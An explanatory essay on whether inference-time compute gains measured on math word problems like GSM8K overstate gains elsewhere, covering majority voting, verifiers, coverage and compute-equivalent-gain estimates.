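# Why math word problems may overstate the inference-time gains available in other domains

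## What inference-time gains are, and the claim that word problems inflate them

Inference-time compute is the computation that a trained language model uses to answer a question. Using more of it can raise the model's score, and this improvement is called an inference-time gain. The simplest way to use more is to ask the model the same question many times and keep one of the answers.

The size of these gains matters for forecasting and policy. Forecasters use training compute to predict what AI systems will be able to do, and some policy proposals use it to decide which systems deserve scrutiny. Both practices become less reliable if a developer can get the same performance by using more compute on each answer, as Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) pointed out in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, written for the research institute Epoch AI. To compare the two uses of compute,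 researchers sometimes restate a gain as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to deliver the same improvement. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) defined that measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* and warned that a gain on one benchmark may not be worth that much training compute overall, because techniques applied after training often help in only one domain. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, similarly describes the trade-off between training and inference as uneven across tasks.

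So it matters which tasks an estimate comes from. Many of the best-known estimates come from math word problems, which may suit inference-time methods unusually well.

### One word problem, many samples

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) released GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school problems that each take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week, and 16 people share them equally. How many does each person eat? The solution takes three steps, since four batches make eight dozen, eight dozen is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6, but the benchmark grades only the final number.

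A language model writes out such working one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how it chooses among them. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so it produces essentially the same solution each time. At higher temperatures it draws at random, favoring more probable tokens, so the same question yields different solutions. Each complete solution is called a sample. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature zero when they allowed the model one try and 0.7 when they allowed it a hundred.

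Five sampled solutions to the problem about Beth's cookies might give the answers 6, 6, 6, 3 and 5. The 3 comes from overlooking that each batch holds two dozen and so counting 48 cookies, and the 5 comes from taking a dozen to be ten. Majority voting compares only the final answers and returns the most common one, here 6. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method as self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, tend to reach the same answer, while mistaken ones are less likely to agree. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, prefer the term "plurality voting" because an answer can win without a majority, for example with two votes out of five if the other three answers all differ from one another.

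Best-of-N instead takes N samples, scores each one, and returns the sample with the highest score, whether or not any other sample agrees with it. The scorer is called a verifier, a term that covers anything that scores or accepts a candidate answer at inference time. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) uses the term similarly broadly. A verifier can be a suite of software tests or a program that checks formal proofs. In Cobbe and colleagues' system, it is a second language model that reads the problem and a proposed solution, without being given the correct answer, and outputs the probability that the solution is correct.

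The two methods can return different answers. Suppose the five samples had been 3, 3, 3, 5 and 6, and the correct answer is 6. Voting would return 3. Best-of-N would return 6 with a good verifier, but could return any of the sampled answers with a bad one.

Coverage is the share of tasks for which at least one of N samples is correct, whether or not the system picks it out, so Beth's problem counts as covered in both versions of the example. (Cobbe and colleagues call it test@N, and programmers usually call it pass@k.) Coverage rises quickly with N. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N is right is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. A model that solves a problem one time in five therefore has about an 89 percent chance of producing at least one correct solution in ten tries. A user benefits only if something picks the correct solution out of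 the ten. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats producing a correct sample and identifying it as separate problems, and *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) makes the gain conditional on the model generating useful candidates and the system evaluating them reliably.

Hariri and colleagues distinguish between spending inference-time compute on sampling complete answers, on extending a single line of reasoning, and on searching over unfinished solutions and dropping the unpromising ones. The worry about word problems applies most directly to sampling complete answers, because that method depends entirely on comparing or checking finished answers.

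### Three properties that people run together

People tend to call word problems "easy to verify" and leave it there. The phrase covers at least three different things.

One is that the answer is short and discrete. Two samples that both end in 6 agree, and a few lines of code can check this. Wang and colleagues' program looks for the words "The answer is" and reads the number that follows. Harder mathematics needs a little more care. *Iterative Deepening Sampling as Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) points out that 1/√3 and √3/3 are the same number, so a vote that counts them as different answers will be wrong. Software that compares expressions symbolically can fix this, but it takes some extra computing time.

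Another is that a person or program can check a proposed answer with much less work than it took to produce. Word problems fit this description less well than their reputation suggests. Brown and colleagues observe that unit tests (small programs that compare a piece of code's output with the expected output) and proof checkers can verify samples automatically, but that word problems have no comparable tool. The obvious way to check a proposed answer of 6 is to redo Beth's arithmetic. Hariri and colleagues nonetheless class mathematics with code as "verifiable". The two descriptions are compatible because a researcher grading a benchmark has the answer key, which a system answering a new question lacks.

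The remaining property is that people agree on what counts as correct. Cobbe and colleagues tested this by having workers solve problems that other workers had written. They then repaired or discarded any problem on which the answers differed. In a further round on a smaller subset, 1.7 percent of the problems still produced disagreement.

An answer key can be wrong even when people agree on what makes an answer correct. One of the three example problems in the paper has such an error. Tina buys 36 sodas for a party of six. Three people drink three each, two drink four each and one drinks five, which makes 22 and leaves 14. The printed solution adds an extra 3 to get 25, and gives the answer as 11. Anyone who follows the sum can see that 11 is a mistake and not a matter of opinion, whereas an essay question has no such standard for settling a dispute.

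Outside arithmetic, a task can easily have some of these properties without the others. A proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, may run to many pages and could take countless other forms, but its validity is not a matter of opinion. A diagnosis can be two words long, and doctors may still disagree about it. Domains also differ in the kind of check they allow, as well as in how checkable their answers are. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) sorts domains by kind of check: symbolic comparison in mathematics, execution in coding, a solver in engineering, and a judgement about meaning in healthcare.

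Here is how five tasks fare, assuming that the system has no answer key.

| Task | Short, discrete answer | Cheap to check | Agreement on what is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem | Yes, one number | Only roughly: solve it again, or ask a trained verifier | Yes |
| Program with tests | No, many programs do the same job | Yes, run the tests | Mostly, as far as the specification is clear |
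| Program without tests | No | In part: a computer can run it, but nothing states the right output | Mostly, as far as the specification is clear |
| Essay | No | No, someone has to read and judge it | Limited: readers agree on bad essays more than on the best one |
| Multi-step computer task, such as rebooking a flight | Rarely: the output is a series of actions | Sometimes, by inspecting the end state, though perhaps too late to undo it | Usually, if the user stated the goal fully |

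Several of these entries are debatable, and a particular task may rate better or worse than its row suggests. For example, an essay that must contain four named facts can be partly checked, and a computer task that ends in "find the cheapest fare" has a single number as its answer.

### The argument in premises

Villalobos and Atkinson came close to stating the argument in 2023. They expected inference-time compute to replace training compute on the largest scale only where a system can check solutions easily and failed attempts do little harm, as with formal proofs and programs that must pass automatic tests. They did not expect many economically relevant tasks to meet those conditions. The argument below extends their reasoning to word problems.

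1. Short, discrete answers permit voting, because separate samples can land on exactly the same answer.
2. Cheap checking permits selection, because a system can generate many candidates and keep one that passes.
3. Clear correctness supplies cheap labels for training verifiers, and it lets researchers measure a gain cleanly.
4. Word problems have these properties, and most other domains lack one or more of them.
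5. Therefore inference-time gains in other domains are smaller.
6. Therefore estimates from word problems do not carry over to other domains.

The opening premise is conceptual. If no two outputs match, every candidate gets one vote and the count is useless. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason ordinary voting does not apply to summaries or creative writing. Whether voting helps where it does apply is an empirical question, since a model can make the same mistake repeatedly.

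The premise about selection is nearly a truism if the check is perfect and free, because the system then submits a correct answer whenever it has generated one, and its score equals its coverage. Real checks make errors and cost money, so how much of the benefit remains is an empirical question.

Cobbe and colleagues' training procedure shows how little work it takes to label solutions to math word problems. They drew 100 solutions to each of about 7,500 training problems and marked each solution right or wrong by its final number alone. This produced about 750,000 labelled examples without anyone having to read them. They acknowledge that this method marks a solution as correct even if it reaches the right number through bad reasoning. Checking the reasoning takes far more work. Davidson and colleagues describe a later verifier for which people labelled 800,000 individual steps, which would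 take more than 1,100 hours at five seconds a step. An essay has no final number to compare, so every label requires a judgement.

Clean measurement differs from the other points on the list because it concerns what researchers can detect. A technique might improve essays considerably while noisy or inconsistent ratings hide the improvement. In that case, the gain would be easiest to detect on word problems, but they would not have exaggerated it.

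Premise 4 is partly a matter of classification and partly an empirical claim. An essay is clearly not a number, but how much valuable work resembles an essay and how much resembles a tested program is a question about the economy, and Villalobos and Atkinson stated only what they expected the answer to be. The claim that gains are smaller in other domains is entirely empirical. It usually appears with the claim that estimates from word problems don't carry over to other domains, but the two differ, because an estimate would be just as misleading for a domain that gained more.

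The weakest step in the argument is inferring that a domain will gain less because it lacks a property of word problems. Discrete answers permit voting, for example, but a domain without them may have a substitute. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the method, wrote that voting needs a fixed set of answers but could in principle extend to open text given a good measure of whether two outputs agree.

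Code supplies the clearest substitute. Two programs may share almost no lines and still do the same thing, and a computer can check this by running both on the same inputs. Chen and colleagues describe a form of voting that groups programs by their outputs and picks one from the largest group. If the task description offers too few inputs to tell the programs apart, a model can write more. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, does roughly this. According to Davidson and colleagues, it groups candidates by how they behave on generated tests and submits one from each of the ten largest groups. Neither method requires knowing the right output in advance.

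For prose, the substitutes are less exact. Chen and colleagues propose showing a language model all the candidates and asking which is most consistent with the rest. *Agreement in Representation Space for Open-Ended Self-Consistency* (2026) looks for agreement in embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text, so that two summaries can count as similar even if their wording differs. In computer tasks, the environment provides some of the checking. A system can learn about its last step from an error message or a rejected password before the attempt is over, and Hariri and colleagues note that inference-time methods can use such feedback, or backtrack, along the way.

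A substitute may work poorly. Programs can share a bug and so agree on the wrong output, the essay most like the others may be the dullest, and feedback that arrives after an email is sent comes too late to stop it. How much of the gain a substitute recovers, and what resources it requires, will vary by domain, and we can't work out either from the form of the answer alone.

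## How gains on word problems were converted into training compute

Cobbe and colleagues, who introduced GSM8K in 2021, found that a model with 6 billion parameters slightly outscored one with 175 billion when the smaller model made 100 attempts at each problem and a verifier chose among them. The larger model answered once. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size.) Cobbe and colleagues called the verifier's benefit "approximately equivalent to a 30x model size increase". Two years later, Davidson and colleagues turned comparisons of this kind into a general measure, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG), and applied it to more than a dozen techniques. Their highest figures for mathematics are in the thousands. Those figures depend heavily on how much benchmark scores improve with model size, which is separate from whether the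 benchmark's answers are short or easy to check.

### The 30-fold figure

Cobbe and colleagues started with GPT-3, a family of OpenAI language models of different sizes, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on a small set of relevant examples. They trained their generator, the model that writes solutions, for only two passes over the 7,500 training problems because longer training made its solutions too alike. Its accuracy on a single try kept rising with more training, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 tries peaked within the first few passes and then fell.

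Cobbe and colleagues then trained a separate verifier of the same size on the generator's labelled solutions. It estimated the chance of success after every token of a solution. It learned more slowly than a verifier that scored only whole solutions, but became more accurate. The researchers suspected that scoring every token made the verifier less likely to memorize answers.

The smaller model, with a verifier, beat the 175-billion-parameter model, which had no verifier but was trained for 20 passes over the same problems. Verification did not help when the training set was small. The smaller model's score rose until it had about 400 solutions to choose from and then declined, apparently because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

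Davidson and colleagues estimate that the method multiplies the compute needed to answer a question by 200, which is consistent with writing 100 solutions and scoring each one. Compute per token is roughly proportional to a model's size, so the small model with its verifier, though it took far less compute to train, used about seven times as much per question as the large model.

GSM8K has since become easy. In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues estimated from the trend in their fine-tuning results that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80 percent of the problems. In *TinyGSM* (2023), Liu, Bubeck and colleagues reached 81.5 percent with a generator and a verifier of 1.3 billion parameters each. They had fine-tuned the generator on 12.3 million synthetic problems written by GPT-3.5, a much stronger model. The verifier, which chose among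 48 candidates, added 13 points to the score. Liu and colleagues also measured GPT-4 at 97 percent with a single attempt. By the original estimate, nearly 2 percent of the problems are faulty, so even a perfect model could hardly do better, and GSM8K can no longer measure the progress models have made since. The 30-fold figure dates from when most GPT-3 models failed most of the problems.

### The definition and the published figures

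Davidson and colleagues define the compute-equivalent gain in four steps.

1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique. The training should be as efficient as possible, so that C is the least compute that yields p.
2. Measure the score p* of a model trained with the same compute C, with the technique.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model would need to reach p* without the technique, again with efficient training.
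4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they usually had to approximate the third step. They searched published results for a smaller model that used the technique and beat a larger model that didn't. The ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller model's is a lower bound on the CEG. This ratio was simple to calculate for Cobbe and colleagues' result because every GPT-3 model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, which makes training compute proportional to model size. Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26, slightly below the rounded figure of 30. For a few techniques, they instead fitted a line to the scores of several model sizes and read C′ off the line.

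Their main figures for the techniques that matter here are as follows. Inference cost is a multiple of the cost without the technique.

| Technique | Where tested | CEG | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | GSM8K | Above 26 | 200 |
| AlphaCode's training and selection techniques | Competitive programming | About 6 | Below 2 |
| Further training on cleaned technical text | Two "STEM" benchmarks | About 5 | 1 |
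| Further training on cleaned technical text | Two "math" benchmarks | Above 67 | 1 |
| The same training plus majority voting | Two "STEM" benchmarks | Above 6 | Above 16 |
| The same training plus majority voting | Two "math" benchmarks | Above 2,000 | Above 64 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | GSM8K | About 9 | Up to 10 |

At first sight, mathematics gains far more than anything else. But several of these rows don't measure what a quick reading suggests.

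In the AlphaCode row, the baseline generated 1,000 candidate programs, discarded those that failed the example tests in the problem statement, and submitted ten of the rest. It therefore already included any gain from sampling many programs. The CEG of 6 covers six further techniques. Five changed the model's training, and together they raised the solve rate of a model with 1 billion parameters from 6.7 to 12.4 percent. The sixth, grouping programs by their behavior, left it at 12.2 percent. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) lists such grouping among the steps essential to the system, so it may matter more with larger pools of programs. The 6 still mostly reflects better training, so comparing it with the verifier's 26 doesn't show how inference-time gains differ between code and mathematics.

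In chain-of-thought prompting, the model uses inference-time compute to write out its working before answering. The user prompts it to do this by showing it a few worked examples. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) tested the method on PaLM, a family of Google models with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. On GSM8K, the prompt improved the 62-billion-parameter model more than switching to the 540-billion-parameter model did, which gives the ratio of about 9. The gains were smaller on most of the other tests of arithmetic and common sense. However, the highest figure came from a toy task outside mathematics, joining the last letters of the words in a name, for which Davidson and colleagues put the CEG above 67.

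A second estimate, from a newer set of models, was much lower. On seven tests, mostly of knowledge and common sense, the CEG was between 1.2 and 2. On the eighth, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems called AQuA, chain of thought raised the largest model's score by more than ten points, but the calculated CEG was 0.05, which taken literally is equivalent to a 95 percent cut in training compute. The calculation failed because, without the chain-of-thought prompt, the model with 175 billion parameters scored lower than the one with 52 billion. The line relating compute to score therefore sloped downward, so no increase in compute along it could match an improvement.

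### Why equal gains produce unequal figures

AQuA is an extreme case of a general dependence. Suppose that a benchmark score rises by s percentage points for every tenfold increase in training compute, and that a technique adds g points. Matching the technique by training alone then takes g/s tenfold increases, so

CEG ≈ 10^(g/s).

For a technique that adds 10 points, the result is 100 if s is 5, 10 if s is 10, and about 3.2 if s is 20. The technique helps the user equally in each case, and the results differ only because a larger training run would have helped by different amounts.

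Davidson and colleagues use this arithmetic twice. In the first case, a verifier trained on human judgements of each reasoning step scored about 8 points more than one trained only on final answers. On the same test, 200 times more training compute had added 20 points, so they calculated that the 8-point gain was equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8, times as much training compute. In the second case, they attribute a gain of 39 points on a question-answering test to an agent program called LATS. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which they take to be a tenfold increase in compute, added 15 points on that test, so the equivalent for LATS is 10^(39/15), or about 400, times as much. They describe the 400 as very uncertain because it relies on a line drawn through only two points.

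The formula also explains the most striking contrast in their figures. The rows on cleaned technical text come from *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), in which Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues trained the three PaLM models further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. They kept the notation in the web pages, much of which ordinary cleaning removes. They named the resulting models Minerva and had each one answer every question many times and take a majority vote.

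They tested Minerva on four benchmarks. MATH consists of middle-school and high-school competition problems, and OCWCourses has 272 undergraduate problems from MIT courses. GSM8K is a set of math word problems, and MMLU-STEM is a multiple-choice test in science, technology and mathematics. The table below applies the formula to the smallest model's scores on these benchmarks. The value of s comes from the difference between the smallest and largest PaLM models, the largest of which used about 67 times as much training compute as the smallest.

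| Benchmark | PaLM 8B | PaLM 540B | Points per tenfold compute (s) | Minerva 8B with voting | Gain over PaLM 8B (g) | 10^(g/s) | Estimate by Davidson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 1.5% | 8.8% | 4.0 | 25.4% | 23.9 | About 950,000 | 1,200,000 |
| OCWCourses | 1.5% | 7.1% | 3.1 | 12.5% | 11.0 | About 3,900 | 2,400 |
| GSM8K | 4.1% | 56.5% | 28.7 | 28.4% | 24.3 | About 7 | 6 |
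| MMLU-STEM | 22.0% | 58.7% | 20.1 | 43.4% | 21.4 | About 12 | 12 |

Scores improved by about 24 points on both MATH and GSM8K, but that gain is equivalent to multiplying training compute by roughly a million on MATH and by seven on GSM8K. Nearly all of this difference arises because scaling PaLM from its smallest to its largest size had added only 7 points on MATH, compared with 52 on GSM8K.

All four benchmarks also have short answers that a program can compare with an answer key. Lewkowycz and colleagues left proofs and open-ended questions out of OCWCourses so that its answers could be checked this way. So the form of the answers can't explain why the CEG is six on one benchmark and more than a million on another.

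A low s also magnifies measurement errors. Adding one point to the gain on MATH would raise the CEG by almost 80 percent, while the same change on GSM8K would raise it by about 8 percent.

### What lies behind "above 2,000"

Davidson and colleagues give their two groups of benchmarks misleading names. The "math" group, with the figure above 2,000, consists of MATH and OCWCourses, though OCWCourses includes problems in solid-state chemistry and special relativity. The "STEM" group, with the figure above 6, consists of MMLU-STEM and GSM8K. GSM8K is the only set of grade-school word problems among the four, so the figure above 2,000 is not evidence about such problems.

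Only a small part of the 2,000 rests on a direct comparison. On MATH and OCWCourses, the smallest Minerva model outscored the largest PaLM model even without voting, which establishes a CEG above 67. There was no larger PaLM model to compare with, so Davidson and colleagues fitted a straight line to three PaLM scores and extended it. Their estimate of 2,400 on OCWCourses assumes that the line holds up to about 36 times the compute of the largest PaLM model, and their estimate on MATH assumes that it holds up to nearly 18,000 times. They say that some of these estimates "seem implausibly high" and suspect that the straight line is wrong. The summary figure appears to be the lower of the two estimates, rounded down, so "above 2,000" is less firmly established than "above 26" or "above 67".

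Much of the gain came from additional training rather than inference. The smallest model gained 24 points on MATH, 12.6 from the training and 11.3 from voting. On the extended line, the training alone has a CEG of 1,700 on MATH and 67 on OCWCourses, and voting multiplies these by about 700 and 36. The smallest Minerva model was trained on 164 billion further tokens, about a fifth as many as in PaLM's original training, and they were mostly technical material of the kind the tests require. Training PaLM for longer on its original mixture would not have supplied the same material.

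Lewkowycz and colleagues also list a result that isolates the effect of voting on word problems. Wang and colleagues had applied a vote over 40 samples to the largest PaLM model, without the additional training, and raised its GSM8K score from 56.5 to 74.4 percent. At 28.7 points per tenfold increase in compute, that 18-point gain corresponds to a CEG of about 4. This estimate also requires extending the line past the largest model. It is far smaller than 2,000, and the gain required 40 times the inference compute.

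### Whether early word-problem benchmarks scaled slowly

If a low s inflates the figures, it matters whether the early benchmarks had one. For GSM8K the answer changed within about two years.

In 2021, larger models helped only moderately. Cobbe and colleagues report 20.6 percent for a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters, and their extrapolation reaches 80 percent at 10¹⁶ parameters, a gain of about 9.5 points for each tenfold increase in size. They considered this discouraging and cited the "exorbitant" size that mathematics would otherwise require as a reason to look for methods that scale better. This is a form of selection, because researchers had the most reason to develop inference-time methods for tasks where larger training runs improved results slowly, and on those tasks any given improvement converts into the largest amount of training compute.

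Chain-of-thought prompting shows the same selection. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* lists three conditions under which the method helps most: a challenging task with several steps, a large model, and a relatively flat scaling curve. GSM8K is its example of a benchmark for which all three hold. On the easiest word problems, which take only one or two steps, PaLM's largest model already scored 90 percent or more without the method, so the gains were small because there was little room to improve, whatever the slope of the scaling curve.

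Once models wrote out their working, however, GSM8K scores no longer stayed flat as compute grew. The PaLM scores in the table above come from prompts that include worked solutions, and they rise by nearly 29 points for each tenfold increase in compute. Scores for Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, rose faster still, from 14.6 percent with 7 billion parameters to 56.8 percent with 70 billion, according to Liu and colleagues. Writing out the working, itself an inference-time technique, made the curve steeper, so a later technique will have a lower CEG even if it adds just as many points.

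The slope also depends on the model family. The verifier in *TinyGSM* added 13.3 points. Making Liu and colleagues' own generators roughly ten times larger, from 125 million parameters to 1.3 billion, added only 5.1 points, presumably because the synthetic problems had already brought the small models close to the larger ones. The verifier's CEG would be about 450 on that slope and about 2 on Llama-2's, assuming that every model in a family was trained on the same amount of text. The same gain in points on the same benchmark can therefore convert to CEGs that differ more than 200-fold.

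MATH was the clearest case of slow scaling, with scores rising four points per tenfold increase in compute. Slow gains are expected when a test is still too hard for every model in the family, and the largest PaLM failed more than nine problems in ten. A straight line through scores so close to zero is a poor guide to how scores will rise once models can solve many of the problems. On GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated that reaching 80 percent would take a model larger than anyone has come near building, but much smaller models passed that score within two years, in large part because of better training data.

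### Other sources of error

Davidson and colleagues list several limitations of their own, and these do not all push in the same direction.

Most of the figures are lower bounds, which can't exceed the size ratio between the largest and smallest models tested. The 26 for verification is the size ratio of two GPT-3 models. The 67 is the ratio of the largest PaLM model to the smallest, and the 9 for chain of thought is the ratio of the largest to the middle one. A technique with a bound of 9 may therefore be as valuable as one with a bound of 67, or more so, and a ranking of domains by these numbers partly reflects which model families researchers used.

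Inefficient training, on the other hand, tends to inflate the figures. The definition of CEG assumes that every model makes the best use of its compute, but PaLM's largest model was trained on too little text for its size. With better training it would have scored higher, and the small model would have had a higher score to beat. Davidson and colleagues conclude that they overestimated the CEG of chain of thought for this reason. The same problem probably affects the verifier result. A rule of thumb they use elsewhere sets the efficient number of training tokens at about twice the square root of the number of arithmetic operations in training. This comes to about 1.1 trillion tokens for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which was trained on only 300 billion. The small model was trained on roughly the right amount.

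The choice of evidence is a further problem. For each technique, Davidson and colleagues used data from a single paper, usually the one that introduced it. Researchers who introduce a technique have an incentive to choose tests on which it does well, and to compare it with larger models when the comparison favors it. Where a benchmark offered several pairs of models, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the pair with the highest ratio. They express little confidence in any single estimate and more in the overall pattern that cheap techniques can improve performance as much as one or two orders of magnitude more training compute would. That pattern covers techniques in general, including new tools and better training data, and doesn't establish that mathematics gains more than other domains.

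### Large figures outside mathematics

The highest reported lower bound on the CEG is for following instructions. OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human demonstrations and then training it against a reward model, a verifier that had learned from people's comparisons of responses. Human judges compared InstructGPT's responses with those of other models. Fine-tuning raised its rating more than a 30-fold increase in model size did, and training against the reward model then raised it more than a further 130-fold increase did. Davidson and colleagues multiplied 30 by 130 and reported a CEG above 3,900.

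Taken at face value, this would refute the claim that mathematics is unusually favorable. But multiplying the factors assumes that the two improvements combine without loss, and they suspect elsewhere that combined techniques fall well short of the product. They also call the measure overly optimistic, because the training aimed to increase human preference. InstructGPT gained nothing on many standard language benchmarks. Most importantly, it still answers once, using the same compute as before. The 3,900 is evidence that a CEG can be enormous outside mathematics, but all the extra computation went into training.

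WebGPT is closer to the methods at issue. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a web browser, trained a reward model on human comparisons of its answers, and used best-of-N to choose among several answers. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model's answers are true, adding all this to a model with 760 million parameters improved its performance more than increasing its size to 175 billion parameters. The CEG is therefore above 220, compared with 26 for word problems. The gain from choosing among answers can't be separated from the gains from the browser and from fine-tuning on demonstrations. The CEG might also be high because larger models without a browser improved little on this test, in which case a low s would be inflating it, as it does on MATH.

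AlphaCode offers a cleaner comparison than either, this time for code. With all the training and selection techniques in place, a model with 300 million parameters that generated a million candidate programs per problem outscored a model with 9 billion parameters that generated a thousand. The larger model took about 100 times more compute to train, so the CEG of sampling 1,000 times as many programs is above 100. As with Cobbe and colleagues' verifier, the small model needed more compute at inference, roughly 33 times as much as the large one if compute per program is proportional to model size. The problems also came with example tests that weeded out many bad candidates, an aid that most programming work lacks. Even so, among the figures that isolate the benefit of generating more candidates or choosing among them, the figure for code is higher than the one for word problems.

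## Short, discrete answers and why voting over them works

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, a majority vote over sampled answers raised the largest PaLM model's GSM8K score by 18 points without a verifier, an answer key or further training. The correct answer can win with a minority of the votes when the wrong answers differ from one another, but voting makes the result worse if most samples agree on the same wrong answer.

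### What a vote estimates

For any question, a model has some probability of ending on each possible answer. The most probable answer is called the mode. A vote over sampled answers estimates the mode, much as an opinion poll estimates which candidate is ahead, and the estimate improves with more samples. With enough samples, voting returns the correct answer exactly when that answer is more probable than any single wrong answer, even if it is less probable than all the wrong answers combined.

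Suppose that a model gives the correct answer with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. One sample is right 40 percent of the time. Now take three samples and settle any tie in favor of the earliest one. The correct answer can win in two ways:

- It appears at least twice. The probability is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352.
- It appears once, in the earliest sample, and the two wrong samples differ. The chance of exactly one correct sample is 3 × 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.432. The wrong samples differ five times in six, and the correct one comes first one time in three, which leaves 0.12.

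Together these give 47.2 percent. If the question has only two possible answers, such as yes and no, two wrong samples always agree and outvote the correct one. A majority vote over three samples is then right only 35.2 percent of the time, and more samples widen the gap.

| Samples | Correct 0.4, six wrong answers at 0.1 each | Correct 0.4, one wrong answer at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
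| 3 | 47.2% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 59.6% | 31.7% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% |

In both columns, the answers are short and discrete, and the model is equally accurate on a single try. Voting works for the word problems but fails for the two-option questions because the errors are distributed differently. Wrong answers to a word problem can be spread over many numbers, while all wrong answers to a two-option question are the same.

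The mathematics of voting dates back to 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet considered a jury choosing between two options, with each juror voting independently. Adding jurors makes the majority more reliable, approaching certainty, if each juror is right more than half the time, and less reliable if each is right less than half the time. *Epistemic democracy* (2001), a paper in political philosophy, generalized the theorem to plurality voting over more than two options. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves a version for language models. As the number of samples grows, the chance that the correct answer gets more votes than a given wrong one approaches 1 if the correct answer is more likely than the wrong one, 0 if it is less likely, and one half if the two are equally likely.

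The number of samples this takes depends on the margin, meaning the mode's probability minus the runner-up's. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that a vote of N samples returns the mode with probability at least

1 − (A − 1)e^(−Nγ²/2),

where A is the number of possible answers and γ is the margin. In the example with six wrong answers, A is 7 and γ is 0.3, so 107 samples guarantee a 95 percent chance. The bound is cautious, and about 40 samples are enough in that case. But the margin enters as a square, so cutting it from 0.3 to 0.05 multiplies the number of samples in the guarantee by 36. Close contests take a long time to settle.

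### The modal ceiling

With more samples, voting accuracy on a benchmark approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call this limit the modal ceiling. More samples bring the score closer to the ceiling but can't raise it. Coverage, however, keeps rising on any problem where the model has some chance of reaching the correct answer. If the most common answer to such a problem is wrong, coverage tends to 100 percent while voting accuracy tends to zero.

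Bay and Yearick measured the ceiling on samples that other researchers had published. All three models are from Meta's Llama family.

| Model | Benchmark | One sample | Vote | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

The GSM8K rows use up to 10,000 samples per problem. The MATH-500 row, which covers 500 problems from MATH, uses 256, and voting gained little there after about 64. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found an even wider gap between voting and coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, where a majority vote stayed near 43 percent while coverage reached 98 percent.

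Voting helped on the MATH-500 samples because the model's errors were scattered. The model gave the correct answer more than half the time on only 20 percent of the problems, but voting got 45 percent right. So on more than half of the problems that voting got right, the correct answer won with a minority of the samples. If all the wrong samples on each problem had agreed, voting would have scored near 20 percent, below the 27 percent that a single sample achieves.

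Wrong answers can scatter less on multiple-choice questions because there are only a few options. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested small models on GPQA Diamond, which has 198 hard science questions with four options each. Voting reduced the chance of a correct answer on 56.6 percent of the questions for a Qwen model, and on 65.7 percent for a Llama model that was barely better than guessing without voting. The frequency of ties also suggests less scatter on multiple choice. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reports ties for first place in 7.5 percent of votes on AIME, a mathematics competition with whole-number answers, and 0.8 percent on GPQA.

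Voting can lower accuracy on most questions without lowering the average score. Suppose a model is right 20 percent of the time on 60 questions, each with one dominant wrong answer, and 70 percent of the time on another 40. A single sample averages 40 percent. With unlimited votes, the model gets all of the 60 wrong and all of the 40 right, which is again 40 percent. Accuracy may also rise at first, because easy questions need few votes to reach the right answer, and then fall as more votes produce wrong majorities on questions where a wrong answer is only slightly more common than the right one.

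A system could avoid the losses if it knew which questions to leave to a single sample. On GSM8K, Wang and colleagues found that a high level of agreement among samples was a good sign that the winning answer was correct. On GPQA, agreement did not track correctness, and *When Self-Consistency Backfires* reports that using it to decide when to vote changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Giving more weight to confident samples doesn't seem to help either. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared seven weighting methods on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat a plain vote after a correction for the number of comparisons. (Reasoning models, the paper's main subject, are wrong less often but repeat their errors more.)

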